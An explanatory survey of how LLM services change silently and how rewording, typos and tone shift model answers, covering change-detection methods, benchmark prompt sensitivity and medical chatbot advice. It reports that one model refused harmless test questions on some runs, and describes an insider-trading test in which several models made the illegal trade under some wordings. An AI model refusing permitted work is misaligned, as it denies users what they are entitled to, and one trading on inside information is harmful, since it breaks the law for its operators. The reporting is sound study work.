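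In response, OpenAI conceded on 20 July that a new version might do worse on some tasks even if most metrics improved. It extended access to the March versions until at least June 2024 and promised not to make changes that would affect the outputs of a dated version. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) thought the lack of release notes might be the bigger story, and asked how developers were "meant to build dependable software" on a platform that changes in undocumented ways.

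### Checking whether a service has changed

Chen and colleagues compared two versions with different names, so their study can't show whether a dated version stays the same. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) later tested this from outside, using four Llama models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) Meta has published. It compared the outputs of commercial services offering these models with those of the originals. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 services gave measurably different distributions of answers.

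Providers' documentation only partly solves the problem. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offered model names with a date or other version label, but only two published a list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety report, and six had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. A single rater did the scoring, though a co-author then audited the evidence.

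### Log-probability tracking, step by step

Repeating the 2023 comparison every hour would be expensive, so newer monitoring methods use very short prompts whose content doesn't matter. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the cheapest. It uses the log probabilities that some services return with each token for the most likely candidates. These are the logarithms of the probabilities from which the software picks the token. Almost any change to a model alters them slightly, even if the change is too small to affect a typical answer.

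1. The monitor sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, with the log probabilities of the top candidates (between 5 and 20 of them, depending on the provider).
2. It repeats the request, because server load makes the values fluctuate even when nothing has changed. In live use it sends one request an hour.
3. It takes two groups of responses, an earlier and a later one, and averages each token's log probability within each group. If a token is missing from a response, the monitor fills in the lowest value in that response.
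4. It computes the average gap between the groups, S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, where aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's earlier and later averages and n is the number of tokens.
5. It decides whether S is larger than chance would produce. In the basic version, it shuffles all the responses into two random groups many times and recalculates S each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one.

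Suppose only two tokens appear. From one day to the next, the first token's average goes from −0.5 to −1.6 and the second's goes from −1.5 to −0.4. Both gaps are 1.1, so S is 1.1. A gap of 1 on this scale means a token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7.

For live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues replaced the shuffling with a stricter rule. They compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the previous 24, and raised an alarm only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This avoids false alarms on services that always fluctuate, but misses small changes.

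In controlled tests on five small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It was more accurate overall than a short algebra quiz, but the difference was within the margin of error. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 with the method and $332 with the quiz.

The team monitored 189 endpoints (each one model served by one provider) for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable.

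OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation. At the average rate, we would expect about six changes, so this is decent evidence that OpenAI was steadier than most, consistent with the promise of 2023. Changes too small to trigger the alarm could still have occurred. OpenAI's GPT-4o triggered one alarm when served by Microsoft's Azure.

The method works only where a provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of reachable endpoints did. The method also doesn't show what caused an alarm. When the team asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it made changes regularly.

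### Near-ties, false alarms and changes that matter

A follow-up method needs only the output tokens. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use the near-ties between tokens that make answers vary at temperature 0. They send random one-token prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. For these prompts, a tiny change to the model usually makes it return only one of the tied tokens, so the monitor only has to check whether both answers still appear.

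The researchers found usable prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. In an earlier trial they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, and eight showed lasting changes. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study, but the endpoints were mostly cheap and the alarm criteria differed. One alarm matched a public changelog, which showed that the provider Together AI had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

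Confirmed cases like this are rare, and some alarms are not caused by a new model. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a monitor that compares 800 short responses at a time. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that different serving software can also make the same model look different. The latest method, *API-TAIL* (2026), allows for these legitimate differences. It kept false alarms within its target on all 26 honest endpoints tested, and needed a few hundred requests to detect a 10% substitution of another model.

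Hardware and routing changes can still matter to users. Chauvin and Lalanne's team cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. But a monitor that queries the API directly can't detect a change to a separate application's system prompt, such as the edit that later caused problems in Claude Code.

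A change detector is therefore best used as a lightweight check that triggers tests on the operator's own tasks. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that developers run such tests before adopting an update and block it automatically if the results fall below a set standard. Choosing the tests is still difficult. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying LLMs safely, proposes counting how often two versions produce a different type of outcome for the same request, such as answering or declining. That count would have caught the rise in GPT-4's refusals to answer survey questions in June 2023. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its opinions, but the count would have missed nearly all of those changes because the model answered almost every question both times.

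## Whether reworded questions still change the answers of current models

When developers test a new model version on their own tasks, the wording of the tests can decide which model looks better. In 2024, researchers found that rewording an instruction changed the rankings of models on many tasks. Later work traced much of this effect to crude scoring. The average scores of current models seem fairly stable across wordings, but individual answers still change. In one labelling task from 2026, rewording the system prompt changed 11 to 16% of the answers.

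### Scoring over many wordings

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) ran about 6.5 million test instances across 20 models and 39 tasks. For 25 of the tasks, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo write an average of more than 200 versions of each task's instruction, and removed by hand those that no longer described the task. The open models answered 100 items with each version.

The researchers used Kendall's W to measure how closely the versions agreed on the ranking of the models. W is 1 if every version gives the same ranking and near 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. With this many versions, it is almost equal to the average rank correlation between two of them. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as picking a rhyme, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder ones. On one of the harder tasks, a model called T0pp came first of 11 with one wording and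 ninth with another. This is an extreme case, because the researchers picked the pair of wordings that disagreed most from the roughly 15,000 pairs that 175 wordings make. The W values are better evidence, and the lower ones still show substantial disagreement.

Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that a score from a single wording says very little, and proposed three scores over many wordings:

- Maximum = the best score across wordings, for a developer who will pick one prompt and keep it
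- Average = the mean score across wordings, for a company reporting how good its model is
- Combined = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average)), for a product that needs a model to be both good and steady

On the rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B scored at most 0.74 but averaged only 0.17 across wordings. Its combined score was the maximum times 1 minus the gap between the two, or 0.74 × 0.43, which is about 0.32. A model that scored 0.50 with every wording would have a combined score of 0.50. A maximum taken from hundreds of tries is partly luck, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the winning prompt on fresh items. Using many wordings takes little effort, since leaving in the faulty machine-written versions barely changed the rankings by any of the three scores.

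Some of their most striking examples look suspicious, however. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4% when asked which of two words was longer, and 70% after the researchers put quotation marks around the words. Guessing would give about 50%, so the 4% score suggests that the model was answering in a form the scoring script didn't accept.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this kind of problem is widespread. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 wordings each, and scored the results in two ways. In the conventional, rigid method, software scored multiple-choice questions, for example, by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, without letting the model write an answer. This can go wrong if the prompt asks for a sentence like "I have chosen option B", since the most probable first token is then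 "I" rather than an option's letter. In the other method, the model wrote its answer and Gemini 2.0 Flash compared it with the correct one.

With rigid scoring, Google's Gemma 2 answered between 25% and 90% of a set of school science questions correctly, depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the grader, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper gives the range with the grader as 17 points, presumably a mistake for 1.7, because 12 scores with that standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart.) For the four open models, the average rank correlation between wordings rose from 0.30 with rigid scoring to 0.92 with the grader.

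Automatic matching seems to be a problem only when it is done badly. On a maths benchmark where the software could recognise equivalent expressions, automatic matching gave rankings as stable as the grader's. The grader also cut the standard deviation for Llama 2, a 2023 model, from 14 points to 2, so the greater stability is not due to models getting better.

The case against the old rankings is strong, but the data from Hua and colleagues don't support their further claim that wording has minimal impact on whether answers are correct. They took 50 questions from each benchmark, collected one model's answers under all 12 wordings, and had three students judge them. Correctness was the same under every wording for only 73% of questions. The figure was 88% for short factual questions and 52% for graduate-level science.

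Comparing the wordings in pairs, as with the repeated GPT-3.5 Turbo runs, turns this into a rough flip rate. Two wordings would disagree about correctness on between 4.5% of questions (if one wording in 12 differs from the rest) and 15% (if the results split six to six). That is similar to the 5–9% of answers that Salinas and Morstatter saw change after small edits to a prompt. Accuracy hardly changes because gains and losses offset each other, as they did in 2024. Again, there were no repeated runs of the same wording to serve as a baseline, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

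The grader also has a prompt, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies how rephrasing the grader's instructions affects the verdicts. Hua and colleagues showed that a second grader gave nearly the same scores, but they don't report rewording the instructions.

Rewording can turn right answers wrong and wrong answers right, which also makes it harder to detect memorised test questions. People often infer that a model saw a benchmark in training if it does worse on a reworded version. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports many cases where a model failed the original question but got a paraphrase right, which memorisation wouldn't explain.

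### Tests that don't depend on matching answers

Rigid matching can't explain changed answers in tests where the model can only return fixed labels. In one such test, *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks by how exposed they are to automation, with a fixed list of allowed values. It then reworded the system prompt three times, keeping every threshold and rule, and relabelled 1,000 tasks. The yes-or-no label changed on 11.3%, 13.0% and 15.7% of them. Most disagreements were between neighbouring levels of exposure, so they were largely borderline cases. The test had no repeat run with unchanged wording, so it's unclear how many labels would have changed anyway.

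In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 the same table of gene measurements and asked for a ranked list of 20 genes, ten times with each of two wordings. Repeats of one wording gave almost identical lists, so chance can't explain much of the difference between wordings. She compared the wordings using the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on either. It was 1.00 for Claude, 0.74 for GPT and 0.08 for Gemini, equivalent to 20, 17 and 3 shared genes.

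Gemini's result may not be as bad as it looks. Riasat points out that one wording put more emphasis on statistical significance and the other on the size of the effect. Those are different ways of ranking genes, so a careful human analyst might also have produced two lists. Claude's perfect score isn't especially reassuring, because in another of Riasat's tests it named 20 genes per run that weren't in the table.

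Tests that check more carefully for changes of meaning tend to find less effect from rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used one model to rewrite 285 questions about what to attend to first, and two others to discard any rewrite that altered the question. None of the four models tested on the remaining 262 shifted its overall behaviour by a statistically reliable amount, though individual answers may still have changed.

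The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests how well models can stand in for survey respondents. People gave matching answers to paraphrased questions about 85% of the time, compared with about 90% for one model and 100% for the other eight. On opinion questions like these, the models are, if anything, too consistent to simulate people accurately.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding recent test of consistency. It uses questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 136 families of prompts, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times on 18 models.

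The strictest score estimates the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a family right on four tries each, or 16 right answers in total. Each prompt is run six times. If c of those runs are right, the chance that four runs drawn at random from the six are all right is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four prompts. If a model gets three prompts right every time and gets the fourth wrong once, the fourth prompt scores 5/15 and the family scores 33%, even though 23 of the 24 answers were right.

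The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict score. The table shows some of the 18 models.

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries | Right on all 16 tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
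| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The last column reflects both rewording and variation between runs, because a family can also fail when the model gives different answers to the same prompt. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got right on some runs and wrong on others. The gap between the third and fourth columns measures only this variation. It is 31 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite but only 0.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which failed nearly the same prompts every time.

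A model also has more chances to fail on a family, which contains four prompts, than on a single prompt. Gemini 4 Carbon got all four tries right on 93.8% of prompts. If the prompts in a family were unrelated, its expected score on families would be 0.938⁴ = 77.4%, and its actual score was 80.5%. Most of the drop from 94% to 81% is therefore expected from asking four questions instead of one.

Even the consistent failures may not be caused by wording. The variants rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of a picture, and the right answer may change with them. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got it wrong on 78 of 108 runs, compared with 11 of 324 runs for the family's other three variants combined. That variant could be harder because of its content rather than its wording. Isolating the effect of wording would require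 rephrasing the question while keeping the picture and the right answer fixed, then comparing the results with repeated runs of a single phrasing.

Like other hand-picked test prompts, these can't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of the models they used while writing the benchmark had failed it. Errors in visual perception, rather than reading, make up 73% of wrong answers. Refusals also count as failures, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of runs, although the questions were harmless. Without those refusals, its strict score would have been 67.4%.

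### An insider-trading scenario in 36 wordings

For moral choices, where accuracy doesn't apply, researchers can still measure how much a model's behaviour varies with wording. Aithos, a foundation that studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, did this in *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, using a published test in which a model plays a trading agent at a struggling company. A colleague passes on a tip about a secret merger, and the model can either trade on it illegally or leave it alone. Aithos wrote the scenario in 36 ways and ran each version 300 times on seven models from 2024 and 2025.

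GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make the illegal trade in every version of the prompt. The other four models' behaviour varied with the wording. Three of them never broke the law with one version but did so 70 to 88% of the time with another. Llama 3.3 70B varied the most, with a gap of 88.7 percentage points between its lowest and highest violation rates. Changing only the company's name from Meridian Partners to Phoenix Asset Management raised Llama's violation rate from 43.0% to 88.3%.

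These differences are much too large to be due to chance. With 300 runs, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points. If all 36 versions had the same true rate, the highest and lowest results would typically be about 12 points apart.

It is less certain that the changes were superficial. In the one rewrite that Aithos shows, the tip comes from "a contact" instead of "a reliable source", and the agent's name changes from Alpha to Gekko, the name of the insider trader in the film *Wall Street*. A model could reasonably treat the first change as relevant, and the second strongly hints at what sort of character to play. The foundation published its data and code but shares the other rewrites only on request, and it names no individual authors. The company-name result seems the most solid, since it's hard to see why the name Phoenix should lead to more crime than the name Meridian.

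The original wording led to more violations than the average rewrite in all four models that broke the law. Aithos suggests that the original may contain cues that people don't notice, or that the models may have picked up the behaviour from published accounts of the test. Either way, testing only the original wording would have overstated how often these models break the law.

### Two accounts of why wording matters

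None of these studies looks inside the model. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, do, by asking which combinations of words an answer depends on. They hide some of the words in a multiple-choice question, record how strongly the model still favours the right answer, and repeat this for every possible combination of hidden words. The strength is v = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right answer. For two words, such as "green" and "hand" in the idiom for a beginner, the interaction is

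I = v(both) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither).

If those four values were 3.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the interaction would be 2.3, which is the part of the effect that appears only when both words are present. The calculation for larger groups of words works the same way but has more terms. All the interactions add up exactly to the model's original score.

The team then made a trivial change to the text around the question and recalculated the interactions. In one example, a model had to say which of four animals does not lay eggs. Writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers" changed its answer from right to wrong. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

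The metric averages the relative change, |I − I′| divided by the mean of |I| and |I′|, over all the interactions large enough to matter. It runs from 0 to 2, where an interaction that doubles scores 0.67 and one that changes sign scores 2. Across 50 open models, the averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, so interactions changed substantially even in the most stable model. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

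Four things went with lower sensitivity:

- fine-tuning a model to follow instructions
- more parameters (weights)
- a dense design, which uses the whole network for every token, rather than a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some parts
- worked examples in the prompt, with most of the benefit coming from the first one

Adding an example is the most useful of these to an operator, because it doesn't require changing the model. The effect of model size is more disputed. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, cites earlier measurements on Llama 2 in which the standard deviation of scores across prompts rose slightly from the smallest model to the largest. A model's internals could vary less across prompts even if its scores do not.

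Qin and colleagues found that all four factors mainly stabilized interactions among a few words, while those among many words remained unstable. This may be partly because an interaction among ten words combines 1,024 measurements, so small changes in each can add up to a large change in the total.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a more general account, built on a Taylor expansion. This is a standard way to estimate how much a function's output changes after a small change in its input. Their argument has five steps:

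1. Take two prompts with the same meaning. At any layer of the network, the model represents each as a long list of numbers, h₀ and h₁. The difference between them is Δh.
2. Treat the rest of the network as a function that turns h into the log probability of the right next token.
3. The gradient at h₀ gives the slope of this function in every direction. For a small Δh, the change in log probability is approximately the gradient multiplied by Δh, entry by entry, and summed.
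4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum can't be larger than the length of the gradient times the length of Δh. This gives a ceiling on how far apart the two log probabilities can be.
5. If the network pulled prompts with the same meaning together, Δh would shrink and the ceiling would come down. So measure Δh from layer to layer.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the length of Δh grew from almost 0 to about 70. The gradient shrank in later layers, but not enough to stop the ceiling from rising. By contrast, an image classifier that Liu and Chu trained for comparison mostly moved its representations of the same kind of object closer together until its last stage. They conclude that language models lack this clustering and so are not guaranteed to treat equivalent prompts alike.

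The comparison is less reliable than it sounds. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu scaled every vector to length 1, which limits distances to 2. A distance of 70 shows that they didn't do this for Llama, so some of the growth could come from the vectors getting longer. A Taylor approximation is also least reliable when the difference is large, and a high upper bound doesn't mean the answer will change much. Liu and Chu found that forcing Δh to zero at a chosen layer reduced sensitivity, but that was almost guaranteed, because the later layers then receive much the same input for both prompts.

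On instructions for open-ended tasks, typos changed the models' internal representation of the prompt most, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, then synonyms. Typos break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, whereas a synonym leaves the rest of the prompt intact. All 11 models tested were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

### Training models to ignore wording

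Training a model on many phrasings of each task is an obvious way to make its answers depend less on wording. Sadrieh's master's thesis at the University of Potsdam compares several ways of doing this on four models. It also helps explain why searching for a single best prompt tends to disappoint. On average, 54% of the variability in results for individual examples came from the particular pairing of phrasing and example. A phrasing that helped with one question hurt with another, and hardly any phrasing was best or worst across all examples.

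The simplest method mixes paraphrases into the training data. A second penalises the model when its output probabilities differ between phrasings, and a third pulls the internal representations of equivalent prompts together. Sadrieh found that mixing in paraphrases raised accuracy the most, but that none of the three reliably made results for individual examples steadier.

The third method, which is close to what Liu and Chu's account suggests should work, performed poorly. Sadrieh attributes this to the training having aligned the representations of the answer labels instead of the prompts. If so, the result is not good evidence against Liu and Chu's account, because aligning the representations of the prompts hasn't been properly tested.

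Sadrieh's own approach changes how the phrasings are combined. In each training step, every phrasing produces a gradient, a set of small pushes on the model's parameters. For 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of the total push. His two methods, adapted from techniques for merging separately trained models, drop some of the pushes, find the prevailing direction for each parameter, and average only the remaining pushes in that direction. For example, if three phrasings pushed a parameter by +3, +2 and −2, ordinary averaging would move it by 1 and these methods would move it by 2.5.

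The method nearly halved the variance on individual examples when training updated all of a model's parameters, and it reduced accuracy only slightly. Training on a plain mix of paraphrases still gave higher accuracy. An operator who only needs good average accuracy might choose the plain mix, but one whose users each see a single answer has more reason to want the steadier model.

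## Typos, slang and irrelevant text in messages to medical assistants

People who ask a chatbot for medical advice usually see a single answer, and their messages are messier than test questions. People misspell words, paste in text with broken spacing, panic, hedge and wander off the subject. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Bad advice can delay care that someone needs or send them to a clinic unnecessarily, so researchers can judge changed answers by their consequences as well as count them.

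### Nine alterations to patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered features of patients' messages that should not affect treatment. They used 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They excluded cases such as prostate cancer, where the patient's sex matters.

Five of the alterations were mechanical: typos, extra spaces and line breaks, all lower case, all capitals, and exclamation marks in place of full stops. For the other four, Llama 3 8B rewrote the message to swap the patient's gender, remove signs of gender, add hesitant words such as "maybe", or add colourful, colloquial ones such as "wow" and "really".

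GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered the messages in the role of a physician. Llama 3 8B then graded each answer yes or no on three recommendations: whether the patient should manage at home, come in to be seen, or get a test, referral or other resource. Gourabathina and colleagues also re-sampled answers to the unaltered messages and subtracted the changes they found between runs. The figures in the table are therefore percentage points above that baseline, averaged over the four models.

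| Alteration | Home-care advice changed either way | Changed towards staying home | Wrongly changed towards staying home | Advice to come in withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
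| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

Clinicians' labels, which cover 60% to 80% of the cases, determine which changes count as wrong. The paper reports an average change towards staying home of 4.6 points and an average wrong change of 4.1, though the nine rows average slightly less, at 3.8 and 3.6. Every figure in the "towards staying home" column is statistically significant except the one for typos.

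The paper's summary figure of 7–9% counts changes in either direction, so it isn't the increase in patients told to stay home. A rough estimate of the net shift uses S, the extra share of answers that changed, and R, the extra share that changed towards less care. If both are shares of all cases, as the definitions suggest, S − R changed towards more care, and the net shift towards less care is R − (S − R), or 2R − S. For colourful language, this is 2 × 6.5 − 12.9, or about 0.1 points, so the largest effect in the table is split almost evenly between more and less care. The net shift is 5 points towards more care for typos and 4 points towards less care for lower case. The average over all nine is about zero.

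For advice to come in, however, the same calculation gives a net shift towards less care under all nine alterations, from 0.7 points for typos to 7.0 for extra spaces. The evidence that altered messages lead to less care therefore comes mainly from the question about visits. Gourabathina and colleagues write that they set out to show that answers change, not that any particular change will reliably occur.

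Some of the measured changes may also come from the grading. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), three-fifths of models' prose answers to patients were conditional plans, and a third asked the patient a question. An answer like "stay home unless you get a fever" is hard to label as yes or no, though Gourabathina and colleagues did check the grader's labels by hand.

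### Differences between men and women

Advice about coming in changed more often for women than for men under most alterations. Women also lost the recommendation to come in more often, including when they should have kept it. Advice about home care often varied more for men, but a greater share of women were wrongly told to stay home. The gaps were similar when the researchers removed signs of gender and compared patients by the gender each model guessed.

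The only gap the paper quantifies is about 7% more errors for women than for men after extra spaces are inserted. But its printed example of that alteration also has the words "male" and "m" scattered through a woman's message. If the models received this text, the gap could come from the contradiction about the patient's sex rather than from the spaces. The printed example of a message with gender removed has a similar problem, because the woman's record now reads "Gender: male". These may be errors only in the printed examples, but the figures for both alterations need checking against the data.

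The researchers also tested diagnosis on about 1,300 exam-style cases, presented either as written summaries or as simulated conversations. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points under each of seven alterations, in every format. This uniformity is suspicious because swapping a patient's gender and changing full stops to exclamation marks are very different edits, and small edits barely moved overall accuracy in Salinas and Morstatter's experiment. Chance variation wouldn't lower accuracy every time, so some other difference between the original and altered runs may be responsible.

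### Synonyms and reordered sentences

In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) made smaller changes to 100 questions from MedMCQA, a large set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. One set replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", and the other rearranged or rephrased sentences. Alkaeed tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and the medical models BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT.

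Two of the metrics compare the wording of an answer with a reference answer. The other two are the response rate (valid responses divided by all responses) and the share of valid responses that followed the instructions. Synonyms lowered the response rate by an average of 2.9 points, and restructured sentences lowered it by 5.2. The share that followed instructions fell by almost the same amounts on average, and the largest drop was 7.4 points, for BioBERT with restructured sentences.

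Restructuring did the most harm, but the effects are modest for a paper whose abstract says models "often break down". On 100 questions, a three-point drop is about three answers, and there is no baseline from repeated runs to compare it with.

The paper also doesn't make clear what counts as a valid response. Its conclusion treats the response rate as accuracy, which would mean that GPT-3.5 got 99% of the original questions right. By comparison, the much newer GPT-5.2 scored 84% in *CLEAR* (2026) on MedMCQA questions with three wrong options. ClinicalBERT and BioBERT are an older kind of model, built to fill in missing words rather than write answers, and the paper doesn't explain how they produced valid replies 98–99% of the time without further training. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often rewording leads to wrong medical advice.

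Both studies used models that are now old. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that accuracy depended much less on who worded the message. When GPT-5.4 wrote the patients' messages instead of Claude Opus 4.6, average accuracy changed by 0.8 points (95% interval −0.6 to 2.1). This was an easy test because both models write fluent prose, and an average can hide changes in individual answers. Some recent systems still have trouble with less tidy messages. *SIM-UT* (2026), an evaluation of medical chatbots on WhatsApp, found that the medical model MedGemma handled mixed English and Hindi poorly, though users in northern India commonly mix the two.

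### Telling noise from evidence in one message

A change of wording is noise if it leaves the clinical facts unchanged, and evidence if it adds a fact, removes one or makes one less certain. The difference is easy to miss, as in an example where Alkaeed gives "The physician recommends starting insulin therapy immediately" as an original sentence and "Immediately, the physician recommends initiating insulin therapy" as an equivalent. In the second version, "immediately" describes the recommendation, so the insulin could start later.

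In one of the cancer cases used by Gourabathina and colleagues, a 51-year-old woman with stage IIIB melanoma has been taking nivolumab and ipilimumab, two drugs that stimulate the immune system, for a month. She writes that she has developed a rash on her arms and legs over the past few days and asks whether it is a side effect.

A reviewer first lists the facts that the advice depends on: her age and diagnosis, the two drugs, when she started them, the rash, where it is and how long she has had it. The reviewer then checks whether the edited message still states each fact with the same certainty. The first three rows below use alterations from the study, and the last two are invented for comparison.

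| Edit | Effect on the facts | Should the advice change? |
|---|---|---|
| Typos or capitals | None | No |
| "Oh god" at the start | None, but she sounds more distressed | Arguable |
| "I think I've developed a rash" | The rash is less certain | Arguable, though a question back would be reasonable |
| Both drugs left out of her record | The main reason to suspect a side effect is gone | Possibly |
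| Blisters in her mouth added | A possible sign of a severe drug reaction | Yes, towards urgent care |

For the first row, any change in advice beyond the repeat-run baseline is an error. For the last two rows, an unchanged answer may be wrong, so a clinician needs to write a new reference answer for the test.

Different changes can affect different models. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) tested the effects of missing clinical information and assertive wording separately. GPT-4o was stable when different kinds of information were missing, but lost accuracy when the prompt stated an outside opinion assertively. Gemini 1.5 Flash was more affected by a missing medical history.

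### Whether tone should affect the advice

The arguable rows suggest that some of the shifts in the first table may be reasonable. Doctors pay attention to how patients talk, and wording can carry information about the patient. A hesitant patient may have milder symptoms, and a distressed one may be in more pain. Even gender may matter in cases that passed the filter. One of the sample Reddit messages comes from a 55-year-old woman asking when an irregular heartbeat calls for medicine to prevent strokes, and a standard score for stroke risk has long added a point for being female. The clinicians labelled only the original messages, so their labels can't show whether these shifts are reasonable.

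To compare how people and models respond to altered messages, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, had 36 medical students and four models judge 800 versions of medical cases. They report that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students. But with AI-written summaries, the students recommended home care over 30% more often than with the original cases, while the models' average advice hardly changed.

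The comparison on gender and style is weaker than it looks because it relies on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to one version of a message predicts the answer to another. A model that answers "no" to every message scores zero, even though its answers never change. The models in this study almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended tests or other resources, so they would have scored low even if they were perfectly consistent. It would have been fairer to compare how often answers changed between versions with how often they changed across repeated runs of the same message.

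The objection has some force for hesitant and colourful language, but very little for spacing and capitals. Typing in lower case reveals almost nothing about an illness, yet it led the models to withdraw advice to come in for care 3.9 points more often than chance variation did.

### Irrelevant sentences in maths problems

Noise is easier to identify in school maths, where the problem has one right answer and a reader can see which facts it needs. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) gives the example of a problem that includes "You have a cat and a dog" and an added sentence giving the probability that the cat weighs 325 grams. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, report that an earlier experiment found accuracy fell by up to 65% when a single irrelevant clause was added. Its data weren't public, so they rebuilt the test and added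 a neutral control clause with the same length and numbers as the irrelevant one. Comparing results for the two clauses shows how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the distraction itself.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested whether such drops persist in later models. Golsefid used a model to write 605 versions of 100 grade-school problems, adding irrelevant but plausible sentences at five levels of severity. Automatic checks rejected versions that altered the numbers or the meaning. The scores for altered problems give more weight to those with more changed text.

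| Model | Original problems | With irrelevant sentences | With typos and similar noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.6% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 94.7% | 93.5% |
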